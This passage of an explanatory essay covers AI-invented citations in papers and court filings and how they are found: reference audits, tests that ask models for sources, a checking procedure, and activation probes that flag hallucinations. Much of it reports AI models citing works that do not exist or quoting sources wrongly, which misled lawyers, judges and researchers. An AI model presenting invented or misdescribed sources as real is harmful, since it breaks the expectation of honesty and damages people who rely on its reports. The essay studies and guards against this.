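2. Are its details right? Hiltzik (2025), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*, reports that a law firm defending Anthropic filed an expert's statement in which Claude had got the title and authors of a paper wrong. The firm called it "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication".
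3. Does it support the claim? In May 2026 a Louisiana judge found seven quotations in a lawyer's brief that were missing from the rulings they supposedly came from or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).
4. Is it reliable, and independent of the model? When the court challenged the lawyers in *Mata*, they submitted copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too.

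A citation can pass the first two questions and fail the third. In *Differences in link hallucination and source comprehension across different large language models*, the digital-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield checked a claim from the US health department's 2025 "MAHA Report" on children's health, that one of the only long-term trials of stimulants had shown no long-term benefit. The report cited a real study of ADHD treatment. But that study began as a 14-month trial of four kinds of treatment, and children in the ordinary-care group usually took stimulants too. If they eventually did as well as children on closely supervised medication, that wouldn't show that stimulants do nothing. Caulfield calls the citation a severe misrepresentation. Looking the study up in a catalogue would have confirmed that it exists, but wouldn't have revealed this problem.

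A claim may be true even if its citation fails a check. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in medicine at Columbia University, explains in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that authors often write a fact first and then ask an AI for a reference. If the AI invents the reference, readers lose their reason for believing the fact. An AI tool that Topaz was using to polish one of his papers inserted an invented reference, which got through several layers of review before an editor noticed it.

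### Counting invented references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, asked the first question about 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers came from three preprint servers, where authors post work before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles. The researchers looked for references to titles that don't exist, in four steps:

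1. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic work, and allowed small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove references that probably weren't academic, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. Now 1.54% were unmatched.
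4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar, and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers had cited the same title.

The language model only tidied the references and never judged whether a work existed, so its own confabulations could hardly have inflated the count.

A reference that fails all four steps may still be real. The work may be missing from the databases, or the software may have garbled its title. Such failures occurred before ChatGPT too, and their rate was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the old rate as background and subtracted it:

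invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

A physicist does the same with a weak radioactive sample. If a Geiger counter clicks 50 times a minute without the sample and 89 times with it, the sample accounts for about 39 clicks a minute. These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
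| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimated 146,932 invented references in the four collections for 2025, assuming that the trends continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they evidently extrapolated from a 10% sample.

Existing checks stopped few of these references. An estimated 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed moderation, although arXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Any real but unindexed works counted among them would also remain, which would raise this figure.

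Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. So a reader who finds several good references in a paper can't assume the rest are good. If one of 40 references is invented, a reader who checks five at random will find it only one time in eight.

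A famous author's name doesn't show that a reference is real. Names in invented references were 22.2% less likely to belong to a real author than names in other references, but the real authors they named had 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable real references.

### Why the estimate can't identify a single invention

In the Geiger counter example, 39 of the 89 clicks come from the sample, but nobody can say which ones. Similarly, if 50 in 10,000 references were unmatched before language models and 89 are unmatched now, each of the 89 has a 44% chance of being invented. In their analysis of who cites invented works, Zhao and colleagues therefore gave each unmatched reference a probability of being invented rather than a verdict. An editor who punished someone for each of the 89 would be wrong in 50 cases. arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban for unchecked model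 output, including invented sources, and enforcing that requires evidence about the particular reference.

Subtraction also assumes that the background hasn't changed, but it might have, because databases need time to add new works. At the time of the audit, a 2025 paper that cites work from the same year could have more unmatched references than a 2021 paper, even if its authors never used a language model. Zhao and colleagues report that further tests gave consistent estimates. They also found more invented references in arXiv fields whose abstracts show more signs of model-written text (correlation 0.44), and the same held for individual papers. This is good but not conclusive evidence that models are involved, because computer scientists adopted models quickly and also cite a lot of very new work.

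A second audit, by Topaz's group, looked for individual invented references. The results appeared in *The Lancet* and are described in The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The group counted a reference as invented only if its title appeared in none of four databases, and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the proportion of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

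Both audits covered PubMed Central, but Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 alone is twice what Topaz's group found in three years. This is partly because the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which links a reference to a particular paper. Only 97.1 million of about 125.6 million references had one, and the audit missed any invented references among the rest. The *Lancet* figure is probably a low count of fairly certain cases, while the larger estimate depends on the background. In both audits, the rate of invented references began to climb steeply in mid-2024. Topaz's group suspects language models but doesn't rule out paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, or changes in how databases index works.

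### Asking models for references

Experimenters can also ask models for references and check whether they exist. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four databases. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and the researchers couldn't find 21.3% of the references it did give.

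The study also shows why the second question needs a separate check. Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 76.6%. But Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in 28.7%. Across all models, the journal was right in 97.1% of such references and the author list in 51.7%. Models typically gave the correct first author and invented the co-authors, so a reader who checks only the title and first author will miss most of these errors.

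Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ran a similar test on ten models in four fields and collected 69,557 references. His software compared each reference with database records and scored it from 0 to 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. He counted references that scored below 80 as hallucinated. The hallucination rates fell sharply when he lowered the threshold to 65.

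| Model | "Hallucinated", threshold 80 | "Hallucinated", threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 23% |
| All ten models | 42% | 17% |

More than half of the "hallucinated" references scored between 65 and 79, and a model with web search classified 71 of 75 references from that range as real. The stricter rate therefore counts both papers that don't exist and real papers whose details are wrong. The lower threshold can also count real papers as hallucinated, since a reference with an exact title but the wrong authors and year would score 60.

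When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the models gave any formal ones. Every model also did worse when asked for recent work than for classic work, as expected if rarely mentioned facts are the hardest for a model to learn.

Invented references are mostly unstable confabulations, which change when the model is asked again. Naser put each request to each model three times, and 88.9% of the references that a model repeated matched a real paper, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Agreement between models was also informative. Of the titles that only one model named, 16.5% were real, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three named. Models rarely invent the same title by chance because there are so many possible wrong answers. But a recurring reference is often just a famous paper, which may not support the claim it is cited for.

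### Why the rates differ so much

In the elicitation studies, models invented between about 10% and nearly 100% of references, while Zhao and colleagues estimated that less than 2% of published references are invented. These rates measure different things, since most references in a paper still come from people who have seen the work, and authors delete some of a model's inventions before they submit. If authors take 4% of their references from a model, the model invents 20% of those, and the authors catch half of the inventions, then 0.4% of the published references are invented, about the rate on arXiv. Many other combinations give the same result, so nobody can work out from the published rate how often models invent references.

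The choice of models and questions also matters. Topaz and colleagues included small models that few scientists would use for writing, and asked for one particular reference per passage. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference they had removed was itself a fabricated one from a published paper. Among the five tested models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

Newer models do much better on easier requests, such as short literature reviews. In 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT gave for such reviews were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, though some models still did. Literature reviews are easier because the model can choose well-known works, whereas filling a gap in a passage on a narrow topic may require one obscure paper.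 The analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. The article also reports Topaz's warning that invented references in published papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use models, including older ones.

### Conference papers and court filings

Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. Their software accepted only references that exactly matched a record. They checked the rest by hand, ignoring small slips such as misspellings, and looked at the cited pages of the journal or proceedings if a web search failed. They found 38 untraceable or substantially reworded titles in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025, and none in the 2021 proceedings.

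Because the background rate is zero, a reference that fails this check is much more suspect than one that fails an automatic search. Bienz and colleagues still couldn't prove that a model wrote any of the 38. No author acknowledged using AI to generate citations, and some may have copied an invented reference from someone else's paper.

Other conferences have similar problems:

- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education from 2025 and 2026. At one conference, SIGCSE TS 2026, 2.3% of the papers had at least one. Most references that first looked suspicious turned out to be ordinary errors or valid variants.
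- GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, reported more than 100 invented references in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Bienz and colleagues note that GPTZero's citation checker wasn't publicly available when they wrote, which made its count hard to verify.

The most cited count of court cases involving AI hallucinations is Charlotin's. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put it at 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 British cases by 28 October, but his total includes suspected ones.

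Lists of court decisions that mention invented citations miss many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts overlook many invented citations and don't mention all the ones they spot, and that state trial courts, whose decisions are hard to search, decide most cases.

Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He largely credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases. He may be right, but he can only count the errors that courts notice, and invented cases are the easiest to notice. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, his count could fall faster than the number of errors.

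Misdescribed cases are already common. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors in court documents. Invented citations made up 53%, misrepresented real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Checking only whether each case existed would therefore have caught about half of these errors.

### Whether the cited pages support the claims

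There is less evidence on the third question, because answering it means reading the sources. Zhao and colleagues believe that real references attached to claims they don't support are more common than invented references, but neither they nor Topaz and colleagues measured this. A fair measurement would also need a background rate, because people misrepresented sources before language models existed.

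Assistants that search the web can link to the pages they use, but the links may be wrong. In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools on news articles. eWeek's *Musk’s Grok 3 ‘94% Inaccurate’* (2025) reports that over 60% of the responses contained incorrect or misleading citations, with rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Some tools invented links, and others cited a copy of the article or credited the wrong publisher. The test mostly measured whether the tools could identify an article, and companies have since replaced the models.

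In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a broader test, in which journalists assessed about 3,000 answers that four assistants gave to news questions. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers. That figure includes both claims without any source and claims that the cited source doesn't support, so the rate for unsupportive sources alone must be lower.

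How an assistant handles its sources seems to affect how well they support its claims. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) built a research assistant that searches a group's own papers in several rounds and must find a supporting sentence before it answers. Its answers contained about twice as many claims that could be traced to a passage the model had read as those of a simpler system that pasted in the five best search results. When the developers removed the paper that held the answer, their assistant declined to answer eight or nine out of every ten questions it had previously answered correctly. This is good evidence that it had been using the papers, though the developers ran the tests themselves. Even so, an assistant can misread a page it has retrieved.

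### Sources that depend on a model

Before the Louisiana brief reached the judge, a law clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Claude was therefore checking its own output, much as the *Mata* lawyers supported cases ChatGPT had given them with copies that ChatGPT had also produced.

One reference that Bienz and colleagues looked up was not in the cited proceedings, but a document with the same title was on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload papers. The document had empty figures and bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline. A reader who checked only the title would have concluded that the source existed.

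Catalogues can also list works that don't exist. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. Their fourth step accepts a title that several papers cite, so their count misses an invented work once enough papers have cited it. A catalogue entry is strong evidence of a work's existence only if it leads to the work itself.

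### A checking procedure

Anyone with access to the sources can follow these steps. The third step is the hardest without a library, because a free abstract may leave out an important qualification.

1. Search for the exact title in a catalogue, or for the case in the court's own records, rather than following the model's link. If nothing turns up, look through the cited issue of the journal and the first author's list of publications. Do this for every reference, since a few good ones say little about the rest.
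2. Copy the authors, year and identifier from the catalogue. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave a model vague descriptions of 104 papers. With web search alone, 6.7% of its references had false details, such as "Manal" for an author named Ma'mon. When a program copied the records straight from a database, none did, but 15.7% of the records belonged to a different paper from the one intended.
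3. Open the source and find the sentence that supports the claim. Compare who or what it is about, the dates, the numbers and how certain the author is. Search for quotations word for word. If no passage supports the claim, treat the claim as unsourced, however relevant the title looks.
4. Find out who wrote the source, when, and what it is based on. If it takes the claim from another source, go to that one. For an important claim, look for a second source that doesn't draw on the first.

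A database search will miss some real works, especially old books and works in languages that the databases cover badly. A failed search is therefore a reason to ask the author for a copy before accusing anyone.

The procedure can't check sentences that have no citation, and it can't detect when an honest, independent source is wrong. It also misses evidence that the model left out. If 20 studies have tested a drug and only four found a benefit, a model asked for support can cite those four accurately. All four references will pass every step, and only a new search that doesn't start from the model's list will find the other 16.

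## Measurements inside the model

Checking sources takes time, and some claims have no source to check. Researchers who have a language model's files can also examine its activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes text. Nobody knows in advance which activations would reveal an invented fact, such as a chemist's birthday, so researchers look for patterns that differ between right and wrong answers. They usually do this by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input.

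### How a probe works

Researchers build a probe in four steps:

1. They collect questions with known answers, and label a set of answers to them as right or wrong.
2. They run the model on each question and answer, and record its activations, usually at one layer and at the last token of the answer. The result is a list of numbers, h, with 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B.
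3. They fit a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the formula below gives values near 1 for right answers and near 0 for wrong ones.
4. They test the probe on questions it hasn't seen.

probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. If a model had only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.5 and 1.5, w·h would be −0.5. Adding a constant of 1 would give 0.5, which the formula converts to a probability of 62%. The weights also define a direction. The further an answer's activations lie along it, the higher the probability the probe gives that the answer is right.

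Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones. A user who wants to accept or reject answers still has to choose a threshold. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold lies halfway between them, the AUROC determines the likelihood ratio.

| AUROC | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in an accepted answer, starting from 80% |
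|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 56% | 44% | 1.3 | 83% |
| 0.76 | 69% | 31% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 0.94 | 86% | 14% | 6.4 | 96% |

### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) built probes for 11 open models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, each with right and wrong answers. The models read these answers rather than writing their own, and no question appeared in both the training and the test data. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers compared methods on four models, where probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 and semantic entropy scored only 0.55 to 0.60.

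This comparison puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because it gives each question a single score and so can't separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. But probes also outperform it in other tests. *CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.62 to 0.66 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA with three models, and 0.78 to 0.82 for an ordinary probe.

Reading a model's activations has little advantage over asking the model directly when the questions don't invite misconceptions. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether given answers were true and used the probability it assigned to "true" as a score. On three sets of science, common-sense and fact-checking questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for reading the activations. On TruthfulQA, whose questions do invite misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.48 in one comparison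 and 0.64 in another, compared with 0.93 and 0.94 for reading the activations.

Probes are most useful for errors that a model makes confidently, which asking the same question repeatedly doesn't catch. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that internal signals were the best at detecting stable confabulations.

The classifier can also be very simple. Cho and colleagues got about the same results by averaging the activations of right and wrong answers separately, then checking which average a new answer's activations were closer to. On GPT-2, this method reached an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labelled answers and 0.76 with 100. A small organisation that runs its own model could label 100 answers in a day.

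Scores are lower when models write the answers themselves. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested several kinds of probe on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.79. The best score for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.79, compared with the 0.94 that Cho and colleagues got for Qwen2-7B. The models and labels also differ, so using supplied answers may explain only part of the gap. Still, a user should expect scores closer to the middle row of the table than to the bottom one.

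### Token-level uncertainty

Zhou and colleagues also tried to improve probes by choosing which tokens to read. Before a model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, it has a raw score for each. The researchers took the K highest raw scores, a₁ to a_K, and calculated

uncertainty = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

The uncertainty is low when the raw scores are high. A probe was then trained on the average activations of tokens where the uncertainty was especially high or low.

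Across the nine combinations of models and question sets, the new probe and a plain probe that read only the last token had the same average AUROC, 0.768. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the new probe was the best method overall. On the trivia questions, neither probe did much better than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training (0.77 to 0.81, against 0.77 to 0.82 for the new probe).

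Another experiment in the paper shows why uncertainty alone is a poor guide when a model reads documents. The researchers asked each question 15 times on its own, 15 times with a correct passage, and 15 times with a misleading one. Misleading passages made models consistently wrong on many questions they had mostly answered correctly before. Their uncertainty on these questions generally fell, when it should have risen because the passage contradicted what they had learned. In one example, a model that read that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election named him as president, with a higher raw score than it had given its original answer. The probe scores come from questions without passages, so they don't show whether a probe would catch such errors.

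### Flagging invented names

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a probe that scores every token as the model writes it, so that a program can highlight a suspicious name immediately. Readers can then see which part of a long answer to check, which they couldn't do from a single score for the whole answer. A name's score is the highest score among its tokens. If a chemist's name has three tokens that score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the name gets 0.8.

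Taking the highest token score lets one suspicious token flag a name, but it also causes more false alarms for long names. If each token of a real name has an independent 2% chance of scoring too high, a five-token name has about a 10% chance of a false alarm.

Names are easier to flag in real time than whole claims. According to *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), names have clear boundaries, whereas a program often has to wait until a sentence ends to extract its claim. But checking only names misses some errors, because a sentence can be false even if every name in it is real. For example, "She studied in Vienna" is false if she actually studied in Graz.

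The labels for this kind of probe also need care. The 2025 study on real-time detection labeled a name as hallucinated if a check found it unsupported or found too little information to decide. A real but obscure chemist could be labeled as hallucinated for lack of information, so a probe trained on these labels may flag obscure people as well as invented ones.

### What a probe may be reading

A probe finds whatever separates the two groups of answers it was given, which may not be truth. Suppose a model gets 90% of football questions right but only 30% of chemistry questions, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A probe that detected only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.81, higher than any score Zhou and colleagues got on TruthfulQA, but it couldn't help anyone decide which chemistry answers to believe.

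Length can mislead in the same way if wrong answers tend to be longer. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, studied detectors that use the pattern of a model's attention, meaning how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Controlling for answer length lowered AUROC by up to 0.28. The remaining signal also reversed between two datasets. Wrong answers went with overly concentrated attention in HaluEval, a general test set, but with overly spread-out attention in MedHallu, a medical one. A detector set up on the first dataset would therefore tend to flag the right answers in the second.

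Cho and colleagues ruled out several of these explanations for their own probes:

- Topic can't explain the result, because the right and wrong answers belong to the same questions.
- Length had little effect. A probe that used only length scored 0.54.
- The exact wording didn't matter much either. The AUROC on paraphrased answers to new questions was 0.926.

The researchers did not rule out every artifact. People wrote TruthfulQA's wrong answers to resemble popular myths, so a probe could learn to recognise what myths sound like rather than whether a claim is false. The researchers say they don't know what the directions they found represent.

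Very high scores may only mean that a test was easy. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 on 400 simple statements, such as that the capital of France is Paris, or that it is Berlin. They cover only 30 countries, 20 chemical elements, 20 literary works and 8 planets, so each entry appears about five times on average. If the same entries appear in both training and test data, a probe can succeed by memorizing them. On all four of the paper's datasets, linear probes scored within 0.01 of more complicated ones. This is evidence against the claim in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection* that linear probes miss important patterns.

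### Falsehoods learned as facts

Probes are trained on labels that come from answers somebody already knows. Errors in those answers therefore become errors in the probe, and a probe trained on well-documented facts may not work on obscure ones.

Falsehoods that the model learned as facts are even harder to detect. If the only biography of a chemist gives the wrong birthday, training on it gives a model no basis for processing that date differently from a correct one. No classifier could then find a difference in the activations.

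Models also learn popular misconceptions from their training text, yet probes do well on these, possibly because the text usually contains corrections too. A model trained on both the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the statement that this is a common mistake may have activations that distinguish the two. Nobody has corrected the chemist's biography. A direct test would be to train a model on invented facts, correct some of them elsewhere in the training text, and see which ones a probe flags. None of the studies discussed here did this, so how well probes detect uncorrected falsehoods is unknown.

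### New subjects, languages and models

Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on one subject usually didn't work on another, though they should have if they detected truth itself. They trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on the science, common-sense and fact-checking questions, then repeated the test with probes trained on several other datasets together.

| Model | Tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on other sets | Trained on several sets, tested on a new one |
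|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The researchers also found the signal in the new subjects when they trained a new probe on each dataset. These probes worked well, but their directions were different. The clearest example is HaluEval, where the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47. A probe that scores 0.18 rates the wrong answer above the right one 82% of the time. A new probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the old one.

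Training the probe on several datasets fixed much of the problem for the more recent models, perhaps because the probe could no longer rely on the peculiarities of one dataset. But these datasets all have known answers, so the improvement doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on a user's obscure questions.

Changing the language causes similar failures. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The largest model answered correctly in English and German that the capital of Irion County in Texas is Mertzon, but named a different place in Hindi and Bengali. When the researchers trained probes on English answers and tested them in the other languages, average AUROC was 20 to 38% lower than in English. On questions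 about capitals, it fell from 0.80 in English to about 0.52 in Urdu, which is hardly better than guessing.

Probes trained on all five languages did nearly as well as probes trained only on the test language. For Urdu, they scored 0.67 and 0.70 respectively on capitals. Faulty translations can't explain the failure of the English probes, because the better probes were tested on the same translations. The models evidently had a usable signal in Urdu that the English probes couldn't detect.

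Probes also fail when moved to another model. A probe trained on the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.59 on the next larger version, and a probe trained on the larger version scored 0.50 on the smaller one. Probes moved between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B scored 0.44 to 0.48. A company that replaces its model therefore has to train its probes again.

### Changing the activations

A probe can read a direction accurately even if the direction has no effect on what the model writes. To test for such an effect, Cho and colleagues intervened as Ferrando and colleagues had, adding α times the probe's direction to the activations while the model was answering.

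With its activations unchanged, Qwen2-7B got 56% of 617 new TruthfulQA questions wrong. Pushing the activations towards "wrong" (α = −5) raised this to 61%, and pushing them towards "right" (α = +5) lowered it to 52%. Pushing them in random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. In six models, the total effect ranged from 3 to 10 percentage points.

The experiment is good evidence that the direction affects the answers, but the effect is small. Even with a strong push towards "right", the model still got more than half the questions wrong, so other parts of the calculation must matter more. The experiment also doesn't show how the direction works. It might help the model find the fact, or just make its answers more cautious.

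The researchers then removed the direction from the activations, and detection fell to chance in all five models they tested. They conclude that the direction is necessary, but this result shows only that the detector depends on it. To show that the model also depends on it, they would have to show that the model's answers get worse without it.

A third experiment swapped parts of the activations between right and wrong answers. The swap worked best with one to five of the hundreds or thousands of available dimensions, so only a few dimensions seem to carry the effect.

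"Intervention" sometimes has a weaker meaning, where the changes affect only a detector's input after the model has written its answer. Kong and colleagues use the word this way when they present their detector as a move from passive observation to active intervention. The detector treats an answer as a network of tokens linked by attention weights. For each link, it estimates how much a small change in the weight would change the detector's error, then strengthens or weakens the link accordingly. These changes can make the detector more accurate without showing what caused the answer. On TruthfulQA, the method scored 0.87 to 0.89, while the group's earlier detector, which lacked this step, scored 0.84 to 0.88.

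Ferrando and colleagues' work on familiar names is still the more convincing example of an intervention, but the direction they changed indicates whether the model recognises a name rather than whether a claim is true.

### What output text alone can reveal

Most people who use a chatbot see only its text. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that nobody can reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions from the text alone, however good the model is, and they offer two proofs.

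The first imagines someone asking what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and in world B it doesn't. The paper calls a model honest if it gives the right answer in A with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and declines in B with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The model receives the same question in both worlds, so its probabilities are the same in both. The two probabilities would therefore have to add up to at least

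2 × (1 − ε)

This is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so no model can be honest in both worlds.

The mathematics is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. The proof keeps the model fixed while the world changes. If Yamamoto's study existed, though, people would probably have written about it, and a model trained on their text would give different probabilities. The proof therefore applies mainly to facts that the training text doesn't mention. For those facts, "I don't know" is honest in the ordinary sense in both worlds, but the paper's definition counts it as dishonest in world A. The proof shows that a model can't know everything, which is less surprising than showing that it can't be honest.

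The second proof concerns training. If it's impractical for a supervisor to check an answer about Yamamoto, the supervisor sees the same text in both worlds and has to give it the same reward. The model then can't learn from the reward when to give that answer and when to decline. This is a problem for claims that are hard to check. But supervisors can check some claims, and a model that learns from those to decline when a name is unfamiliar may also do so when the supervisor can't check.

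Both arguments also rely on a true and an invented answer with identical wording. Such pairs exist, but true and invented answers can still differ on average. Mason and Anand tested four models on 200 questions, half of which had no answer, and found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.63. Stated confidence was highest for invented answers, so its AUROC was only 0.28 to 0.36. They treat this as a failure, but reversing the ranking, so that less confident answers are rated more likely to be true, would give an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72 using text alone.

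They propose that companies publish the model's uncertainty about each token, which scored 0.757. They argue that ordinary training can't make a model certain of wrong tokens without making it less accurate. This claim is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' finding that assistants make far more confident errors than base models. It also conflicts with the paper's own finding that models were more certain of invented citations than of real ones. On TruthfulQA, token uncertainty scored only 0.51 to 0.52 in Cho and colleagues' comparison.

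Good evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the text of a single answer contains only a little information about whether the answer is true. A reader who needs more has to get it from repeated answers, the model's internals or an outside source.

### Who can look inside

Developers can read the activations of their own models, and anyone with suitable hardware can read those of an open model. Someone who wants a probe for an open model should label at least a few hundred of the model's own answers, on the subjects and in the languages they work with, and set some aside for testing. The test set should include false statements about famous people and true ones about obscure people, to check that the probe isn't just detecting how famous the person is.

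Users of closed models such as ChatGPT can't make these measurements. Mason and Anand point out that early commercial interfaces returned token probabilities, but most leading models now return only text. A company could show a probe's score next to each answer, but customers could verify its accuracy only by checking a sample of answers themselves.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a partial workaround for closed models. A second, open model reads the closed model's answer, and a probe uses the second model's activations to judge whether the supplied documents support that answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.894 on the pooled test data and 0.859 when averaged over the separate tasks. The second figure is more informative because some tasks contain more hallucinations than others, so a probe can raise its pooled score just by recognising the task.

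The method has the same weaknesses as other probes. The training and test data share one set of labelling rules, so a good score may partly reflect those rules. Each probe works only with one reading model, one layer and one level of numerical precision. The method also can't detect mistakes in the documents themselves.

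## AI systems that check AI output, and the regress

Most readers can't measure a model's activations or look up every claim it makes, so many of them paste its answer into a second model and ask whether it is right. That only helps if the second model is a good checker, and a third model used to check the second would need checking too. Harry Collins, the sociologist who objected to calibration, described a similar circle in experimental physics, which he called the experimenters' regress. To know whether a result is correct, experimenters need to know that their instrument is good, but they judge the instrument by whether it gives correct results.

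### Weber's gravity waves

Collins's main example is the search for gravity waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium cylinders, which should vibrate when a wave passes. Six other experiments found nothing. But nobody had ever detected a gravity wave, so nobody knew what a working detector should show. Deciding whether Weber's detector or the other six were faulty required knowing whether strong waves were reaching the Earth.

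Experimenters can usually escape this circle by calibrating the instrument on something known. Those looking for gravity waves had to use a substitute, such as an acoustic pulse of known energy. Collins argued that a substitute gives no independent reason to trust the detector, because the test assumes that a gravity wave would affect it as the pulse does. He concluded that physicists settled the dispute by negotiation, in which careers and other interests mattered, rather than by a test of who was right.

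Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that they had good reasons to reject Weber's result:

- The critics exchanged data and analysis programs, and confirmed one another's results.
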